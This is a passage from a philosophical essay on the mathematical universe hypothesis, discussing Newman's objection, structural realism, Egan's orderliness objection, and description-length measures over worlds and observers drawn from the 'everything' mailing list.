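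We can't solve this by counting only the basic relations. The basic relations of physics hold between things like particles and fields, and one neuron making another fire isn't among them. If defined relations never counted, brains wouldn't run programs either. Someone who believes that all structures exist therefore has to accept some defined relations and reject others.

### Which relations count

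Lewis offers one way to do this. He held that some properties are perfectly natural, meaning they mark real similarities between things. Mass and charge are plausible examples, while being at temperature T or T+2 is not. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi used naturalness to answer Newman, since a claim that the world has a certain structure under *natural* relations is not trivial. Their answer accepts something close to what Newman called absurd. That may be no worse than the alternative, because without some such distinction, Putnam's labels describe a rock as well as its temperature does.

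Opponents can still ask where the distinction comes from. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2017) describes a similar exchange about a related argument of Putnam's. G. H. Merrill replied to Putnam that not every contrived set of objects corresponds to a physical property. Putnam thought what counts as physical depends on which terms our best theory uses. Landini calls the result "something of a stalemate".

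Natural relations are harder to find in mathematics than in physics. We can build any logic circuit from AND and NOT gates, or from NAND gates alone, and we can define each set of operations in terms of the other. Mathematicians usually treat the two sets as different presentations of the same structure. Someone who relies on natural relations would have to say that one presentation is right, or find a rule that gives the same answer under both. Naturalness also seems to come in degrees. Being a neuron is less natural than having a charge, and it isn't clear how natural a relation must be for a mind to depend on it.

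Another answer is that we know some relations directly. Newman thought that Russell needed at least one, causal proximity, which holds between events that are near each other or overlap. Russell agreed that his original claim was "either false or trivial". In a letter that Landini quotes, he told Newman that he had always assumed some continuity in space and time between what we perceive and what we don't. He thought that we could perceive the overlap of events. Landini argues that Russell never regarded Newman's objection as fatal, because this assumption was enough to answer it.

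Newman saw a problem with his own remedy. We learn about proximity from things we perceive, but must then apply the idea to events inside atoms, which nobody perceives. Computational functionalists face a further problem. They explain experience by the programs a system runs, but would now explain which programs it runs by relations that we can pick out only through experience. The circle isn't vicious if we merely learn through experience about relations that were already there, but then acquaintance doesn't explain what makes those relations the right ones.

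Structural realists agree that science describes the structure of the world but disagree about whether there is anything else. Epistemic structural realists think that things also have natures of their own, but that we can know only the structure. Ontic structural realists think structure is what fundamentally exists. Newman's objection is a serious problem for the epistemic view, at least in Russell's version. James Ladyman and Don Ross say the objection doesn't affect the ontic view, because on that view a relation is not just a list of the things it connects.

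Berenstain and Ladyman hold in *Ontic Structural Realism and Modality* that the world has an objective *modal* structure, which concerns what is possible and what must happen, and that this structure includes natural necessity. The relation "follows" on the chessboard has no such necessity, since nothing about one square makes anything happen at another.

### What each side has to supply

Ontic structural realism comes close to Tegmark's position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as a version of it. Bas van Fraassen objects that if everything is structure, we can't use structure to explain how a physical structure differs from a merely mathematical one. Simon Saunders replies that mathematics may describe the world's structure without the world being mathematical, which is also Aaronson's view. Ladyman and Ross argue that nobody can explain what makes the world's structure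 physical.

Stopping there is awkward for someone who thinks that only a physical world can run programs. Natural necessity is probably the best candidate for what being physical adds, because it would also determine which relations a mapping has to respect. But they must then explain how natural necessity differs from the necessity with which a rule and a row entail the next row. One difference is that the laws of nature could apparently have been different, while a function can't have different values and still be the same function. Tegmark would answer that a world with different laws is another structure.

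The other main candidate is an intrinsic nature that physical things have in addition to their relations. Frank Jackson, who accepts such a nature, says that "we know next to nothing" about it. Computational functionalists can't easily appeal to it, since they think it makes no difference what a mind is made of. If they say that a mind needs some intrinsic nature but that any will do, they have to explain why.

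Someone who believes that all mathematical structures exist doesn't have to explain what being physical adds, but still needs some relations within each structure to be privileged. These relations must include a neuron's effect on its neighbour and exclude the relation "follows" on a chessboard. They could propose that a relation is privileged if it has a short enough definition in terms of the structure's basic relations. But the length of a definition depends on which relations we treat as basic, and on their view a structure with "follows" among its basic relations also exists.

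## Whether the order of the observed world is evidence

If every structure exists, some structures contain people exactly like us who will see the laws of physics fail tomorrow. Egan rejects his own dust theory, in which scattered states form worlds, for a similar reason. He thinks our world is "far too orderly" for the theory to be true.

Observers need enough order for their brains to keep working and give them continuous experiences, but that doesn't require distant stars to obey the same simple laws as nearby objects. Egan argues that if the dust contained every arrangement with observers in it, arrangements that surrounded them with chaos would outnumber the uniformly lawful ones by billions to one. Geoff Smith raised a similar objection in an online discussion of the novel in 2000. Egan admits that he has never made his dissatisfaction precise.

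His count already leaves out every arrangement without observers, so we can't answer him by saying that only observers in orderly worlds would exist to ask about order.

### Counting continuations

Suppose that everything we have observed so far fits some law, and that our next observations amount to *n* bits. Only one of the 2ⁿ possible continuations follows the law. If all of them exist and count equally, the lawful one has a share of 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for *n* = 100. Hal Finney, another member of the "everything" list, roughly estimated in *Information content of the brain* (1999) that human vision takes in a hundred million bits a second. At that rate, we would receive a hundred bits in a microsecond.

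The small share is not evidence by itself, because each lawless continuation has the same share and one of the continuations has to come next. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) makes the related point that a measure gives the size of a set of worlds but doesn't define what makes a particular world typical. The paper suggests that a world is typical if it fits no effective description that applies to only a negligible share of worlds. A lawful continuation is untypical in roughly this sense, since the short description "the law holds throughout" singles it out.

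We also need a rival to equal counting, such as the theory that there is only one world and the law governs it. That theory makes the lawful continuation nearly certain, so seeing that continuation favours it over equal counting by a factor of about 10³⁰.

This comparison assumes that we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all observers. Finney doubted that such reasoning could explain much about a person who lives only once. He pointed out that he was rich by the standards of most people in the world, and that nobody could rerun the universe to see whether he would be poor next time. Dai replied that such explanations always fail for somebody, and that he was at least not "temporarily formed out of bouncing air molecules". Dai thought the assumption could explain what we already know but could not support new predictions, because each of us already knows who we are. Egan's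 objection requires the assumption only for explanation, because it concerns order we have already seen.

### Why infinitely many worlds can't have equal weights

The calculation above needs a measure, a rule that gives weights to worlds or observers so that we can say which experiences to expect. Tegmark suggested in the 1990s that all mathematical structures start with "equal statistical weight". Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) that this is impossible, because there are infinitely many structures and their weights should add up to 1. If each structure had a weight of one in a million, any two million of them would total 2, and any other equal weight above zero leads to the same problem.

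Schmidhuber gave a simpler illustration on the mailing list. We can't say how probable it is that a whole number is a square until we have given the whole numbers weights, and those weights can't all be equal. Finney answered by asking how probable it is that a whole number is even. If we give each number *n* a weight of 1/2ⁿ, the even numbers together get

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

although most people would say a half. We do get a half if we look at the first thousand numbers, then the first million, and so on, and see what the proportion approaches. Finney thought that limits like this were the best method for an infinite space, which has no natural starting point. But a limit depends on the order in which we count. If we list the numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, we include every number once, and the proportion of even ones approaches a third. Whole numbers at least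 have a customary order, but mathematical structures don't.

Cosmologists call the task of choosing the weights the measure problem. Tegmark replies that they haven't solved it even for the infinite space that some theories of the early universe predict, so the problem hardly refutes his hypothesis. That is fair. Without a measure, his hypothesis doesn't predict disorder, so Egan's objection can't refute it. But Tegmark also can't claim that it predicts the order we observe.

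Tegmark later suggested that only structures with computable relations exist, which he calls the computable universe hypothesis. This leaves a smaller collection of worlds. It allows a function that determines whether a number is prime, but not one that determines whether any given program will ever stop, because Turing proved that no program can compute such a function. Tegmark's main motive was to avoid difficulties connected with Gödel's theorem, but the hypothesis also bears on the measure problem. There are still infinitely many computable structures, so we can't give them all equal weight, but each has a finite description, and we can weight them by the length of that description.

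The hypothesis excludes quantities that vary continuously. Nearly every successful theory of physics uses such quantities, so physicists would have to reformulate those theories.

### Weighting worlds by their shortest descriptions

Schmidhuber favours giving more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. In the simplest version, a world whose shortest generating program is *L* bits long has a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the weight.

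Standish derives these unequal weights from equal ones. He treats every description as an infinite string of bits in which only the first few matter, and gives all the infinite strings equal weight. If a world's description uses three bits, one in eight of the strings begins with it, but if it uses ten bits, only one in 1,024 does.

To apply this to Egan's objection, suppose again that a law has held so far, and that the program for a world in which it always holds is *L* bits long. A program for a world in which the law fails must also include the law, because it has to generate the same past. It needs a further *c* bits to specify that the law fails and when, and *n* bits to specify what happens instead. Each lawless world therefore has a weight of 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺ᶜ⁺ⁿ⁾. There are about 2ⁿ such worlds, so the *n* bits cancel and their total weight is about 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺ᶜ⁾, which is smaller than the lawful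 world's weight by a factor of about 2ᶜ.

| | Equal weights | Weights by shortest description |
|---|---|---|
| The lawful continuation | 2⁻ⁿ | 2⁻ᴸ |
| Each lawless continuation | 2⁻ⁿ | 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺ᶜ⁺ⁿ⁾ |
| All lawless continuations together | Almost 1 | About 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺ᶜ⁾ |
| Odds if *n* = 100 and *c* = 20 | About 10³⁰ to 1 in favour of a break | About a million to 1 against a break |

The million comes from 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and it applies to a break at one particular moment. If ten of the twenty bits specify which of about a thousand moments the break happens at, the odds against a break at *some* time in that period are only about a thousand to one. But the risk of a break doesn't grow without limit as the period gets longer, because later moments take more bits to specify.

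We can use the same weights to make predictions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that, for any sequence a computer can generate, such as the digits of π, these predictions soon give the correct next digit a high probability. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the example of a long series of 1s, after which the weights favor another 1. It adds that we can define the weights using programs without claiming that the universe is a computation.

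Restricting which structures compute would not replace a measure. In 1999, Alastair Malcolm described a universe that comes into existence in 1850, whose definition lists every particle's later position, and which follows our laws only closely enough that we believe they hold. He argued that such contrived universes outnumber simple ones, so we should expect to notice occasional breaks in the laws, such as a white rabbit scuttling across a ceiling. Members of the list went on to call any such break a white rabbit. Mallah replied that a structure with everything written out in advance runs no computation and so contains no observers. But a program that follows our laws until noon tomorrow and then adds a rabbit does run a computation, so Mallah needs a measure too.

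### Weighting the observers in a world

Weighting worlds is not enough, because a short program can produce enormous output. A program that counts up from 1 forever takes about a hundred bits, and it eventually prints a number that encodes your whole life. If that number received the full weight of the counting program, we should expect to be encoded in such numbers, surrounded by noise.

Dai suggested adding the cost of finding the observer. If *p* is the length of the program that produces a world, and *q* is the length of a program that picks out a particular experience from that world, then the world contributes

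2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺ᵠ⁾

to the weight of the experience. We then add up the contributions from all worlds. *Summary of UDASSA* combines such weights with the assumption that you should think of your present moment as a random draw from all moments of experience. Finney, who did much to develop the idea, noted that Dai had suggested it without necessarily advocating it.

Finney estimated the costs of producing seventy years of one person's experience in three ways.

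| What the program does | Bits to produce the experiences | Bits to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 1, 2, 3 and so on | About 10² | About 10³⁹ |
| Simulates only a brain and feeds it recorded sensations | 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²⁷ | Almost none |
| Simulates a lawful universe in which brains evolve | About 10⁷ | 10¹³ to 2 × 10²⁷ |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about how much detail a brain's description needs. The low estimate, 10¹³, covers the synapses of the cerebral cortex, while the high estimate, 2 × 10²⁷, covers every molecule in the brain. If the low estimate is right, the lawful universe has by far the shortest description, because it produces the sensations and they don't have to be recorded separately. If the high estimate is right, its description is about as long as that of a brain in a fake world, and the argument no longer explains why we seem to live in a real one. Finney thought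 the high estimate included far more detail than a mind needs.

The counting program contributes almost nothing because finding the life in its output takes as much information as writing that life down, as with the books in Moravec's library. Minds in rocks contribute almost nothing for the same reason. Finney's example in *Computability of consciousness* (1999) is a couch that can be read as Albert Einstein's mind under some mapping. Suppose that one of Einstein's experiences takes a billion bits to write down, and that reading it from his brain takes ten million bits. Reading it from the couch takes a billion bits, because the mapping has to contain the whole experience, just as the rock's mapping had to contain the 10,000 bits of labels. The couch then contributes less than the brain by a factor of 2 to the power of 990 million.

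Dai's proposal therefore allows that Einstein's mind is in the couch, but the couch adds almost nothing to the weight of Einstein's experiences. If we find a shorter way to write those experiences down, the mapping can use that and ignore the couch. Millhouse's simplicity criterion also needs a point at which a mapping becomes too long. Dai's proposal avoids this difficulty because a longer mapping contributes less weight.

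It is harder to say what the weight means for the person having the experience. As Finney noted, a mind doesn't "know" whether noise surrounds it, so it should be equally conscious either way. Pain doesn't seem to hurt less when the mind feeling it is hard to locate in the noise. Defenders can answer that the weight concerns how much we should expect an experience, not how intense it is. But they still have to explain why we should expect an experience less if it exists and is just as vivid as any other.

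The proposal also suggests an answer to a question Tegmark left open: whether a universe that already exists as a structure exists "more" if somebody runs it on a computer. Finney thought that a simulation increases the simulated world's weight, because a shorter program can then find that world inside ours. If so, Moravec was wrong to think that people who simulate suffering merely observe it.

Some of the proposal's other consequences are awkward. In a universe with a single history, it takes about 280 bits to pick out a region the size of a brain and about 60 more to pick out a tenth of a second. But according to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly divides into branches, so we would also have to specify the branch. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) feared that this would leave observers in such a universe with almost no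 weight. The proposal would then count strongly against a serious physical theory on non-experimental grounds. It also implies that if people ever run human minds on very small or very fast computers, we should be surprised to find ourselves among those minds, because they are harder to locate.

### The choice of a language

The length of a world's description depends on the language used, as does the length of Millhouse's mappings. If translating from one language into another adds 1,000 bits, the weights a world gets under the two languages can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, which is more than enough to reverse odds of a million to one.

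Suppose the shortest program in some language produces our world until noon tomorrow and chaos afterwards. Someone who used that language would expect chaos tomorrow afternoon. When it didn't arrive, they would come to agree with the rest of us, which is why the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. But there are other languages whose shortest programs produce chaos the day after tomorrow, or on any later day, and no amount of evidence rules out all of them.

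The same freedom affects whether furniture counts as implementing a mind. Finney hoped that description length would give an objective answer about Einstein and the couch, but he admitted that we can "cook the books" by choosing a language in which the couch's mapping is short. According to a message in another 1999 discussion, if the language decides whether something is conscious, we need a single language for the entire universe, and it is hard to see any basis for choosing one.

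By 2007, Dai had turned against the approach. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, he asks what could make one universal computer the right one for defining the weights, and says we don't know what a justification would look like. He also objects that computation covers only a small part of mathematics. In *is induction unformalizable?*, he imagines aliens selling black boxes that supposedly solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop. Our best scientists test a box and find nothing wrong with it. But an AI that protects the Earth from fraud weights possible worlds by description length, and gives no weight to worlds where such a box could work. It therefore blocks the sale, and no test could change its decision. Dai tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, which covers much more of mathematics, but he then had to choose which set theory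 to use.

### A rule made for the purpose

Even with an agreed language, we could have chosen a different kind of rule for weighting worlds. Schmidhuber prefers weights that also favour worlds a computer can generate quickly. He uses these weights to predict that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a short and fast algorithm that nobody has found yet. Weights that don't depend on running time don't support this prediction in the same way.

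Paddy Leahy complained on the list in 2005 that "We can get whatever answer we like by picking the right measure." He suspected that if our universe had been obviously complicated, people would have written papers about natural measures that give more weight to complexity. He added that if everything exists, we should consider every possible measure, and would then need a measure on the measures, and so on forever.

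Finney replied that mathematicians had studied these weights for decades before anyone applied them to universes. So nobody invented them to rescue the hypothesis that everything exists, but that doesn't fully answer Leahy. Ray Solomonoff introduced the weights as a method of induction, and people value methods that prefer simple laws because such methods have worked in our orderly world. In a world where those methods had failed, mathematicians might still have studied the weights, but hardly anyone would have called them natural.

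Finney's other reply is more useful because it makes the rule testable. If short descriptions have so much weight, our universe should be about the simplest that can contain observers. Yet some cellular automata have far simpler rules than our physics. Stephen Wolfram estimated that between one in 100 and one in 100,000 simple systems produce stable structures with interesting behaviour. Picking out one in 100,000 takes about 17 bits, whereas Finney thought a program for our laws might take kilobytes or megabytes. He concluded that either our universe is much simpler than it looks, or these simple systems can't produce living beings. If both turned out to be false, the order we see would be evidence against the weighting, because our universe would be more complicated than observers require.

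### What a single physical world takes for granted

The claim that there is only one physical world does not by itself explain why that world is orderly. People who believe it seem to have an easier explanation, that the world has laws and the next hundred bits follow them, but this assumes the laws. A single world could also be lawless, or could obey our laws only until noon tomorrow. If we treat all 2¹⁰⁰ continuations as equally likely before we look, the lawful one has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, the same as before.

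Scientists avoid this result by treating simple laws as more probable from the start. They therefore rely on something like the weights that Schmidhuber defends, which raise the same problem about language. So the order of the world counts strongly against equal weights, whether we give them to worlds that all exist or to worlds that might have existed, but we can't tell from it whether there is one world or many.

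A single universe may also need a measure for its observers. If it is large enough or lasts long enough, particles will occasionally come together by chance to form brains with false memories of an orderly past. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and in some theories they outnumber ordinary people. Someone who believes in such a universe has to explain why we shouldn't expect to be one of them. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) starts from what an observer should expect to experience next, using weights based on description length. It concludes that we should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. It also predicts that observers will seem to live in an external world with simple laws, which standard physics "simply assumes". But it gets this prediction by assuming that simplicity governs what observers experience next. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic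 idealism* (2024), says it does not claim that machines physically carry out the computations that look to us like external worlds.

The one-world and many-worlds views differ mainly in what the weights are. If only one world exists, the weights can be our degrees of belief about which world it is, and nothing in the world has to correspond to them. If all worlds exist, we are uncertain only about where we are, and we need a reason to expect to be in a world with a short description rather than in one of the far more numerous complicated ones. Dai eventually answered that the weights can express how much we care about what happens in each world. That may be enough for making decisions, but it can't explain the order we see, because caring more about orderly worlds doesn't make us more likely to live in one.

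The alternative is that some structures really exist to a greater degree, or have more weight, than others. But anyone who holds this view has to explain why one structure has more weight than another, which is close to the question Tegmark hoped to avoid, of why only some structures are physical. Someone who believes in a physical universe could then say that by "physical" they had always meant having a high weight.
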